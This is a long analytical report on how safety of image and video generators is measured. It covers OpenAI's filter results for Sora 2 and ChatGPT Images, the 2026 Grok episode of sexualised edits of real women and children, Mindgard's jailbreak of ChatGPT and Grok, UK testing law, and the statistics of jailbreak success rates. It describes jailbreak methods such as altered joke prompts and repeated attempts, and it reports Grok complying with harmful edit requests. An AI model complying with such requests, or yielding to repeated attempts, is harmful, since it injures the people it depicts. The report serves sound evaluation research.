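For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts through red teaming and ran them on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that discourages harmful output. It then graded the videos and checked which ones the production filters would block. This tests the output filters separately from the model's own safety training.

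The published scores are the share of unsafe videos blocked and the share of harmless ones let through. Per 1,000 videos of each kind, the filters made the following errors:

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 40 | 38 |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 16 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 49 | 30 |
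| Political persuasion | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 32 | 9 |

The filters missed the fewest unsafe videos in the self-harm category, where they also blocked the most harmless ones, which is what a strict threshold would produce. For sexual content, they made fewer errors of both kinds when the video used someone's likeness. A stricter threshold alone would not explain that, so the filters evidently told safe and unsafe videos apart more accurately for those videos.

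Sora 2's 49 missed violent videos per 1,000 and GPT-4o's 45 unsafe outputs aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. The Sora figure is a share of videos already judged unsafe, while the GPT-4o figure is a share of test requests, including many for which the generator may have drawn nothing harmful. Sora 2's final rate per request would be lower than its filter's miss rate, because the public version should produce fewer unsafe videos and an input filter blocks some prompts before generation.

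OpenAI used the red teamers' findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds, but does not state whether it kept the test prompts separate from the prompts used for these adjustments. If it did not, the filters would score higher on the test than on new prompts of equal difficulty.

### Images 2.0: two filters on the same pictures

OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) describes prompts designed to produce forbidden images in every category the company tracks. OpenAI checked whether each filter would have caught each unsafe image, which shows how much the filters overlap. It tested both the standard mode and the thinking mode, which reasons before generating an image.

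| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged unsafe | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe images caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Unsafe images caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Unsafe images missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The last row follows from two quantities:

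share of images that are unsafe and missed = share of images that are unsafe × share of unsafe images that both filters miss

The final rate of unsafe images is 0.220 × 0.039 in standard mode and 0.067 × 0.125 in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced less than a third as many unsafe images per request, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them, so the final rates were almost equal. The miss rate was likely higher because the thinking model turned the obvious requests into safe pictures, leaving the filters with the harder cases. The share of unsafe images that a filter catches therefore depends on the generator, and an unchanged filter can look worse after the generator improves.

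The image filter caught more unsafe images overall, but the prompt filter caught 60 that the image filter missed in standard mode and 49 in thinking mode. If the two filters' errors were unrelated, both would miss about 20 of the 685 images in standard mode and 56 of the 464 in thinking mode. Both actually missed 27 and 58, which is not much higher, so their errors are mostly unrelated.

OpenAI produced thinking mode's 6,944 images by running the same prompts more than once, because the first run yielded too few unsafe images to measure the filters well. These images carry less information than images from 6,944 separate prompts would. A model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Repeating the judgment reduces random errors but not consistent ones, and OpenAI reports no comparison with human labels.

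A diagram can look harmless and still contain dangerous information, so OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess pictures, such as infographics, made from prompts about dangerous substances. The expert found that a limited number were accurate enough to help a novice. For version 2.5, OpenAI adapted existing language-model tests of biology and cybersecurity. The generator had to write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither of the two 2.5 models reached OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in either field, though it kept the stricter biological safeguards.

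### Images 2.5: three outcomes

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, and reran version 2.0 for comparison. With Sunburst, the system produced a safe image for 77.0% of prompts overall, blocked 21.9% and showed an unsafe image for 1.09%.

OpenAI labels higher shares of safe images and of blocked requests as better, but the three shares add up to 100%, so when one of these two rises, the other often falls. A drop in blocked requests can be an improvement if the generator produces safe images instead.

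OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts. In the table, that number and the counts in the last two columns are estimates based on the percentages.

| Category | Prompts | Safe image, Sunburst | Blocked, Sunburst | Unsafe images shown, Sunburst | Unsafe images shown, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 10.4% | 89.1% | 1 | 4 |
| Hate | 555 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 83.1% | 16.3% | 3 | 9 |
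| Extremism | 39 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 265 | 76.6% | 22.3% | 3 | 4 |
| Political | 282 | 90.4% | 9.2% | 1 | 3 |
| Abuse | 118 | 72.9% | 25.4% | 2 | 3 |
| Wrongdoing | 245 | 86.9% | 10.2% | 7 | 6 |
| Other | 914 | 74.5% | 23.9% | 15 | 19 |

The published rate for extremism fell from 2.56% to 0.00%, apparently from one picture to none. Overall, the number of unsafe pictures shown fell from about 51 to 34. OpenAI compared the versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where their outcomes differed, and found no statistically significant change in unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category. The overall rise in safe pictures, from 75.2% to 77.0%, was significant. The results therefore support the claim that Sunburst draws safe pictures more often than its predecessor, but they don't establish that fewer unsafe pictures reach users.

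Sexual content differs from the other categories. Sunburst produced a safe image for only about one in ten sexual prompts, and the system blocked nearly all the rest. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on the filters. Anyone who got past them would probably get far more forbidden images than in a category such as hate, where most prompts already lead to safe images.

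The filters were weakest on wrongdoing. They blocked about 25 of those requests and let 7 unsafe images through, so they missed at least 22% of the unsafe images, and more if some of the blocked requests would have produced safe ones. For sexual content, the corresponding figure is 1 in 173. Both figures rest on small counts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI put jailbreak attempts in the largest category, "other", together with religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and image-based requests. The card therefore gives no success rate for prompts wrapped in jailbreak templates.

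The two cards also give different rates for version 2.0. In April, 0.87% of its test images were unsafe and missed by both filters, but in the September comparison the rate was 1.64%. The September percentages fit a test of roughly 3,110 prompts, so OpenAI may have reused the April set. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 27 to 51 such images. A different judge or changed filters could, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. In September it ran versions 2.0 and 2.5 on the same prompts, and Sunburst's rate of 1.09% was lower than version 2.0's. If OpenAI had compared Sunburst only with the April figure for version 2.0, safety would have seemed to decline.

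### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

In both the 2.0 and 2.5 cards, OpenAI warns that the results do not represent production traffic, meaning the requests that people actually send. Few people send prompts designed to break the rules, so Sunburst's 1.09% can't be used to estimate how many unsafe images the product makes. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 4, 2026) that people were making 4 billion images a week, so even one unsafe image per million would mean 4,000 a week.

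To estimate how many of the images it delivers are harmful, OpenAI would need to have a random sample of them judged, with extra sampling for rare and serious harms. It has the access to do this, and says it monitors its systems both live and afterwards. The system cards for its image generators do not give a rate from such a sample.

According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, version 2.6 has its own system card, which covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The September percentages do not necessarily apply to this version, since OpenAI limits them to the models and safeguards it tested then.

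### Over-refusal

Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card reports how often the system refuses allowed requests. Their main tests use only prompts designed to produce violations, so a system that blocked every request would score perfectly. The GPT-4o results show that an extra layer can lower the unsafe rate while also refusing substantially more allowed requests.

*OVERT*, a test set by Cheng and colleagues, provides an independent measure of DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator. DALL-E 3 gave 151 fewer unsafe responses per 1,000 harmful prompts on the ChatGPT website than through the API, but it also wrongly refused 332 more of every 1,000 harmless prompts.

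This is a better trade-off than the five-to-one ratio in OpenAI's GPT-4o test, but the interface left much more harm to prevent, and the first reductions are usually the easiest. Cheng and colleagues also chose harmless prompts that were likely to be refused, so the website's 51.7% refusal rate doesn't measure how often it refused ordinary requests.

The API is not always more permissive than ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complained that GPT-Image-2 refused requests through the API, even on its low moderation setting, that always succeeded in ChatGPT. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the error message quoted in the post identifies the output filter as the layer that blocked the pictures and sexual content as the reason. Outside researchers could record such messages to measure some of the layers separately.

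### What developers and outsiders can each test

A developer can switch off one layer and leave the others running, as OpenAI did with the chat model's refusals, or remove a generator's safety training, as OpenAI did for Sora 2. It can also test a single component. OpenAI ran the classifier that estimates whether an uploaded photograph shows a child on nearly 4,000 images. The classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children because, at launch, users were not allowed to edit realistic pictures of children.

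Developers can also test a generator before release, when they can still change it in response to poor results. Outside testers usually have to wait for the public version, and the developer may change its filters during their tests.

Outsiders cannot check much of what OpenAI publishes. Without the prompts, they cannot tell whether the hard prompts are really hard or whether near-duplicates inflate the count. OpenAI also doesn't publish the judge's instructions or error rates. It acknowledges in the 2.5 card that its automated labels may contain errors, but readers cannot correct for errors of unknown size. If the judge missed half the unsafe images that the filters also missed, the true rate of unsafe images shown would be twice the published one. This is plausible because a judge and a filter built by the same company from the same policy may miss the same images.

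OpenAI has reason to keep the prompts private, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train on the test. It could still publish the number of prompts and the judge's error rates, and let an independent group label a random sample of the pictures.

Google Cloud's guides to its image and video generators help customers configure a product, but they do not include figures on how often unsafe pictures get through, so there is nothing to compare with OpenAI's rates.

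Outside testers can look for prompts that the developer did not think of. For instance, the search by Kharlapenko and colleagues found prompts that produced confirmed violations on GPT-Image-2. Outside testers can also run the same prompts on several companies' products, whereas a system card covers only one company's models. Hard prompts from either developers or outside testers are not a good guide to how generators handle ordinary requests, which led to harmful images from both ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok in 2026.

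## Harmful images produced by ordinary requests: Grok and ChatGPT in 2026

In the first days of 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. They asked in plain words, and Grok posted the results publicly. In June, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, got sexual and violent pictures from ChatGPT with a prompt that did not ask for them. The usual test set would have been a poor way to find either fault, for different reasons.

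### What people asked Grok to do

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X. Users could ask it to alter a photograph, and it posted the new picture publicly. According to The Independent, X introduced the editing feature on December 29, 2025. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that users asked Grok to remove the clothes of the person in a photograph, put the person in a bikini, or change the pose to a sexual one. Some of the people shown were influencers, musicians or actresses, and others appeared to be ordinary X users. Indicator reports that Grok also accepted requests meant to degrade victims of violence, including one to add swimwear to the body of a woman who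 had just been killed.

None of this required a jailbreak. In the requests that reporters describe, users openly said what they wanted, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) attributes the problem to weak guardrails. xAI had also deliberately made Grok more permissive than its competitors in at least one respect. The previous August, according to TechSpot, it had added a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual material.

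### What the estimates of scale count

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 pictures, one to identify pictures of women and the other to identify sexual pictures, and people checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures. AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 pictures, along with 50,000 user requests.

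| Estimate by | Period | What counted | Share of pictures | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised imagery of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
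| AI Forensics | Published January 5 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 41% and 65%. The Center's count of 12,995 out of 20,000, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from what each group counted. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, so about 43% of all pictures showed women in minimal attire. According to Newswav, the Center's total included almost two million photorealistic pictures of women, also about 43%. All three groups used AI models for at least part of the sorting, so they may share some errors, but the agreement makes an estimate of around two million sexualised pictures of women fairly reliable.

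The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised pictures of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Even a low rate of false alarms would also distort this estimate much more than the one for adults, because wrongly flagging one picture in a thousand would add 20 to the count unless a person removed them.

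Copyleaks, an AI detection company, counted roughly one nonconsensual sexualised picture a minute on December 31, while the Center's total works out at about 190 a minute. The two figures measure different things, because Copyleaks counted only the stream of pictures it could observe, on the day the surge began, and called its estimate conservative.

According to Newswav, the Center could not determine whether the people shown had consented or what the original photographs looked like. The three million pictures may therefore include some that people made of themselves and some edited from photographs that already showed swimwear.

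### What X and the regulators did

On January 8 (January 9 according to The Independent), X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The number of pictures fell sharply, though The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that non-subscribers could still edit photographs. On January 14 X added a rule for all users. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, in any country. A second restriction, on generating such pictures, applied only where they were illegal.

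Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States were among the countries whose governments began investigations. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened one into X in January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on the investigation in October. In the European Union, a ban on certain AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026).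 (INHOPE is an association of hotlines that receive reports of such material.)

Grok's rapid change of behaviour in January suggests that xAI could have blocked many of these requests from the start. The original fault may therefore have been in xAI's policy, and testing does not help if the developer has decided to allow the result. It is not clear what xAI tested before releasing the feature, and neither X nor xAI answered Conger and colleagues' request for comment. xAI's testers may never have tried such requests, or they may have reported the problem before the release.

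### A joke prompt that produced violent pictures

Mindgard started with an instruction that people were sharing because ChatGPT's responses to it were funny. It changed the instruction slightly and got graphic pictures, according to a BBC report republished by Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* adds that the altered instruction seemed harmless and did not directly request such content. The BBC reviewed examples made with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Mindgard also warned that the model could be misused to make sexual deepfakes of real people, but the reports describe no such picture.

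OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). The safeguards were at best a partial fix. Graphic Online's copy of the BBC report includes a redacted picture that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt. The researchers also told the BBC that small changes could still mislead the model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

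In July, Mindgard reported that the technique worked on Grok too. It produced nude women and bloody body parts, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), though the pictures looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. When Axios tried the prompt itself, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard's reply was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and both accounts can be true. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

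chance of at least one harmful picture in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing a harmful picture, for example, someone who tried ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, while someone who tried a hundred times would almost certainly get at least one harmful picture. Axios gives no success rate, so the finding shows that the prompt can produce such pictures but not how often. Mindgard sells security testing and has an interest in drawing attention to such faults, but the BBC saw examples and Axios saw a video demonstration.

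Axios calls the prompt a jailbreak, but it apparently contained no harmful request to wrap or disguise, so whether a jailbreak was needed depends partly on how the term is defined. Researchers adapted the wording and looked for bad results, which makes this a less ordinary use than the requests to Grok. But the original prompt was circulating widely, and a user could plausibly have made a similar change by accident.

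OpenAI's April results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 already included unsafe pictures that both filters missed. Outsiders don't have the test prompts, so they cannot tell whether any of those pictures resembled Mindgard's, and it would be wrong to infer that OpenAI's private tests had failed to find the weakness.

### Whether public test sets could have found the faults

For Grok, the most obvious obstacle is that I2P, CoPro, T2VSafetyBench and T2I-RiskyPrompt consist only of text. A generator can produce a recognisable person from a text prompt only if it has learned that person's face, so the categories for real people in such sets mostly cover politicians and other public figures. Many of the people in Grok's pictures were not public figures. No generator could have drawn them from their names, but Grok could work from an uploaded photograph.

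JailBreakV-28K and the image half of the AILuminate benchmark submit pictures, but to models that answer in text. *UniSAFE*, whose tests include image editing, is closer to the Grok case, as are *SafeGen-Bench* and *VPA-Guard*, which use start images for videos. All three date from 2026, so they could hardly have warned anyone before X released its feature in December 2025.

The usual judges would have missed the problem even if the tests had used the right format. A nudity detector is unlikely to flag a picture of a woman in a bikini, and the *RISE* auditors' labels counted only explicit violations. The same picture could appear harmlessly in a clothing catalogue, so a judge would need the original photograph and the request as well as the result to recognise the problem. The developer's policy would also have to forbid that kind of edit.

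But a purpose-built test would have been easy to make. Testers could photograph adult volunteers, submit the photographs with plain requests to change their clothing, and record how often the system complies. A few dozen requests would probably have been enough to expose the problem, because Grok complied so readily. Testers would not need a language model to invent elaborate wording, and rewording would become useful only after the system started to refuse. A follow-up test should then cover requests with the same purpose but different garments, such as the leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

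The ChatGPT fault would have been harder to find with a ready-made set of test prompts. Builders who start from a list of harms write requests that contain the harmful element, even if they describe it mildly. Lee and colleagues, for instance, put a specific unsafe trigger in every request. That method is unlikely to produce a prompt that asks for nothing forbidden. A fixed set also cannot include a joke that spread after the set's release. In addition, a tester who makes only one picture per prompt will usually miss a result that occurs once in twenty attempts.

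The Adversarial Nibbler contest is a closer model for this kind of search because participants could follow up on anything odd in the pictures they got. Mindgard apparently worked similarly, starting from a prompt that people were already using.

### Consent, demand and spread

Musk's bikini picture and the pictures of women who had not agreed to them came from the same kind of edit. The difference between the joke and the abuse was whether the person shown had consented, which neither a generator nor a judge can determine from the photograph or the request. X's rule of January 14 avoids the problem by forbidding the edit for everyone, including people who want to alter pictures of themselves. Some over-refusal is probably unavoidable unless a platform can verify who is in the picture and what that person has agreed to.

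A test set also says nothing about how many people will ask. The number of harmful pictures that a system delivers is

harmful pictures = requests made × share that seek this harm × share of those that succeed

The attack success rate estimates only the last of these. Grok's account produced 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The new editing feature presumably contributed, but it had been available for two days before the surge. Even a perfect measure of Grok's compliance could not have predicted that its owner would popularise the feature on New Year's Eve. Similarly, the number of pictures fell when X restricted the feature to paying users, though Grok may have been just as compliant with those who paid.

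The harm also depends on where the pictures appear. A picture made in a private app may stay on one person's phone, whereas Grok's account published its pictures on the network where many of the women had posted the originals. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok's output was far larger, though a still picture takes much less work than a video. The published totals for Grok include the number of pictures but not how many different people appeared in them or how many users saw each one, and both numbers would be needed to judge the harm.

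A platform has that information, but outsiders depend on what they can collect. Conger and colleagues obtained their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X; a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images made without consent, a problem that extends well beyond Grok. The public estimates do not include pictures made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

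### Why ordinary testing leaves out child sexual abuse material

Testers can ask adult volunteers for consent to generate pictures of them, but in most circumstances they cannot test whether a model will produce sexual pictures of children. British law prohibits making or possessing child sexual abuse material however it is produced, so a tester whose prompt succeeds may have committed a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) notes that this applies even if the tester creates the picture inadvertently.

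Developers have therefore relied on methods that the UK's AI Security Institute calls indirect and imperfect in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. For example, OpenAI tested whether a classifier recognises children in uploaded photographs. A developer can also test whether its system refuses to generate sexual images of adults. But good results on both tests do not prove that the system will refuse to generate sexual images of children, because image models can combine elements they learned separately.

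The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that the law also blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce extreme pornography or intimate images of people without their consent, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did.

In November 2025 the government proposed a way round this, and it became law in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. An earlier version of the bill allowed authorised tests only for investigating tools built to make child sexual abuse images. The Act also covers testing whether any technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, so it would apply to an ordinary image generator. The government could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and could attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. The offences covered include making indecent images of children, creating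 a purported intimate image of an adult, and requesting one.

The relevant sections came into force on June 29, 2026, but they only let a minister create a defence through regulations. Parliament has to approve those regulations, and the minister must then authorise each tester. The government does not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026, so the Act does not yet protect companies or researchers who run these tests, including academic teams that want to add the category to a public test set.

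AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. It is working with the Home Office on conditions that would stop sensitive material from leaking and protect the people who have to look at it. Such secrecy seems necessary, but it will make the results hard for outsiders to check. AISI adds that testing a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models.

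## When two success rates can be compared

Success rates from two tests of the same generator can differ by a factor of more than 80, and both could be accurate because the tests measure different things. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 0.36% of prompts about hate. Kharlapenko and colleagues attacked GPT-Image-2, the generator in that product, and estimated a success rate of 31.0% for hateful images.

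*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains when success rates can be meaningfully compared. Its examples come from jailbreaks of language models, but the reasoning applies equally to image and video generators.

### The probability behind a rate

Chouldechova's team, who all work at Microsoft, treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability:

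success probability = the chance that a request drawn from population D, run under conditions C, leads to an output that meets criterion s

The criterion s is what the testers count as success, such as a violation of a written policy. D is the population of requests that the test set represents. C covers everything else about the attempt, including the system's settings, the attacker's resources and the number of tries. Changing any of the three changes the probability, even if the system stays the same.

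The two hate figures differ in all three. OpenAI applied its own policy to a fixed set of hard prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched for prompts that worked on this generator, had Gemini judge the images by criteria they wrote themselves, and then scaled down its count. They also gave each prompt three attempts, which explains only part of the gap. If the three images were independent, 31.0% per prompt would correspond to 11.6% per image, still more than 30 times OpenAI's figure. The published results do not show how much of the remaining difference comes from the prompts, the criteria or the judges.

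Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately estimate its probability. Using the same procedure for both rates is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. For example, comparing how often a system produces toxic text in English and French requires different prompts for each language but the same definition of "toxic".

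A success rate can be invalid because the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written in 2024 to break companies' usage policies. Ten of these were about political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly break no rule for two. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. Chu and colleagues' reported success rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of unsafe behaviour. The political category in T2I-RiskyPrompt, which includes official portraits, has a similar weakness.

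Comparisons between categories are also risky, because testers rarely check that the prompts are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. In the *RISE* audit, GPT-Image-2's rate was higher for hateful images than for nudity, which may partly reflect a difference in prompt difficulty.

### Repeated attempts

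The formula for Mindgard's repeated attempts on Grok, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, applies to any prompt that a tester tries n times independently. A prompt that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 14.3% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless images will wrongly flag at least one image for 14.3% of harmless prompts if the tester makes three images from each.

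The formula cannot convert one published rate into another, because prompts differ in their chance of success. If every prompt in a set has a 5% chance of working on each try, 49 tries raise the success rate to 92%. If one prompt in twenty always works and the others never do, the rate stays at 5% however many times the tester tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models each attempt as having an unknown chance of success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a related pattern in jailbreaks of multimodal models, where the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. This is much slower than the roughly exponential fall that the formula gives for a single prompt.

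Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition after finding an unequal comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for a rival method, GCG. Their method sampled 392 responses to each request and chose the most promising, while GCG sampled only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

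The new experiment used the same 100 requests and 49 combinations of settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. The researchers sampled 49 responses to each request under each combination. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. When the researchers counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, but others had gone from practically no chance per response to a small one, which adds up to a large chance over 49 tries. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate for single responses rose more clearly.

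Repeating a plain request can work about as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues and sent each one, in plain words, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with a setting that made its responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%, though the two teams used different judges.

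*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect at an ordinary setting. The researchers sent 50 AdvBench requests to the same small model without any jailbreak. One try per request produced no successes, but with 100 tries per request, a language-model judge counted half the requests as successful. These results could both occur if every request had a 0.7% chance of success per try. About half the requests would then succeed within 100 tries, while a single pass through all 50 would produce no successes about 71% of the time.

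Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On another model, Vicuna, a rewriting attack with five searches succeeded on 64% of requests, and a fictional template with one response succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the template five responses and the rewriting attack one search, the template reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

### Correcting for the judge

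Even with the same requests and number of tries, a judge's errors can create a difference between systems. On average,

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful output half the time. A judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet it reports a harmful-output rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if its recall and false-alarm rate are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Testers therefore need to measure recall and the false-alarm rate for each system, not just overall accuracy.

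Nguyen and colleagues found much larger differences between judges. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of attacks that translated requests into little-used languages as successes, while the language-model judge counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. A phrase search counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal.

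Kharlapenko and colleagues' correction for hateful images on DALL·E 3 shows what a tester can do with a known precision. Gemini counted 69.9% of the prompts as successful, and its precision on a labelled sample was 0.47:

69.9% × 0.47 = 32.9%

The corrected figure of 32.9% is still rough. The precision comes from only about 45 flagged images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 22% to 43%. Gemini also missed some violations, and dividing 32.9% by its recall of 0.84 gives about 39%. The auditors measured precision per image but applied it to prompts with three images each. A prompt with several flagged images has several chances to contain a real violation, so the corrected figure may also be too low for this reason.

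An error in the other direction is also possible, because precision depends on how common violations are. A quarter of the images in the labelled sample were violations, and Gemini wrongly flagged about 32% of the rest. If its error rates stayed the same on a collection with 5% violations, its precision would fall from 0.47 to 0.12. A tester can safely multiply by precision only if the labelled sample resembles the outputs in the test.

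### Zero failures and confidence intervals

A test with no harmful outputs does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate.

Miao and colleagues ran up to 689 prompts on each video generator. If a generator produced nothing harmful for 689 independent requests drawn at random, its true rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 4,350 per million requests. If the judge caught only 70% of violations, that limit would rise to about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million requests without a harmful output, even with a perfect judge.

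Near-duplicates raise this upper limit because a repeated request adds little information. If the 689 requests were versions of only 100 different ones, and all versions of a request gave the same result, the upper limit would be about 3%.

Shared templates cause the same problem when some requests do succeed. The usual 95% confidence interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

Suppose a tester combines 50 base requests with 20 templates and gets a success rate of 30% on the 1,000 prompts. The formula, which treats the prompts as independent, gives a margin of 2.8 percentage points. If the base request always determines the result, there are only 50 independent observations, and the margin is 12.7 points. If the template always determines it, there are only 20, and the margin is about 20 points. For real prompt sets, the margin usually falls between 2.8 points and these larger values.

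Testers can allow for this with clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the method for language-model tests. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

A confidence interval only estimates how much the result would vary if the tester drew more requests in the same way, so it cannot correct for a biased choice of requests. Suppose 90% of harmful requests to a system are text alone and succeed 2% of the time, while 10% include an uploaded photograph and succeed 60% of the time. The true success rate is 7.8%. A tester who sent 10,000 text-only requests would measure about 2%, with a margin of error of 0.3 points, and sending more would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. A tester who had tried both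 kinds could correct the error by weighting each kind's success rate by how common that kind is, but this is impossible if one kind was never tested.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main tests and what their results can support.

| Test | Source of requests | Wrapping or alteration | System tested | Attempts per request | Judge | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
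| DeepMind, 2022 | Language model | None | Text chatbot | One | Trained classifier | Some ways of writing questions find more failures |
| T2VSafetyBench, by Miao and colleagues | Users, researchers, GPT-4 | Some altered prompts | Nine video generators | One | GPT-4o and volunteers | A rough ranking of those generators in 2024 |
| JailBreakV-28K | Older sets, researchers, GPT models | Mostly templates that had already worked | Ten open models that write text | One per text and image | Llama Guard | The accompanying image hardly matters |
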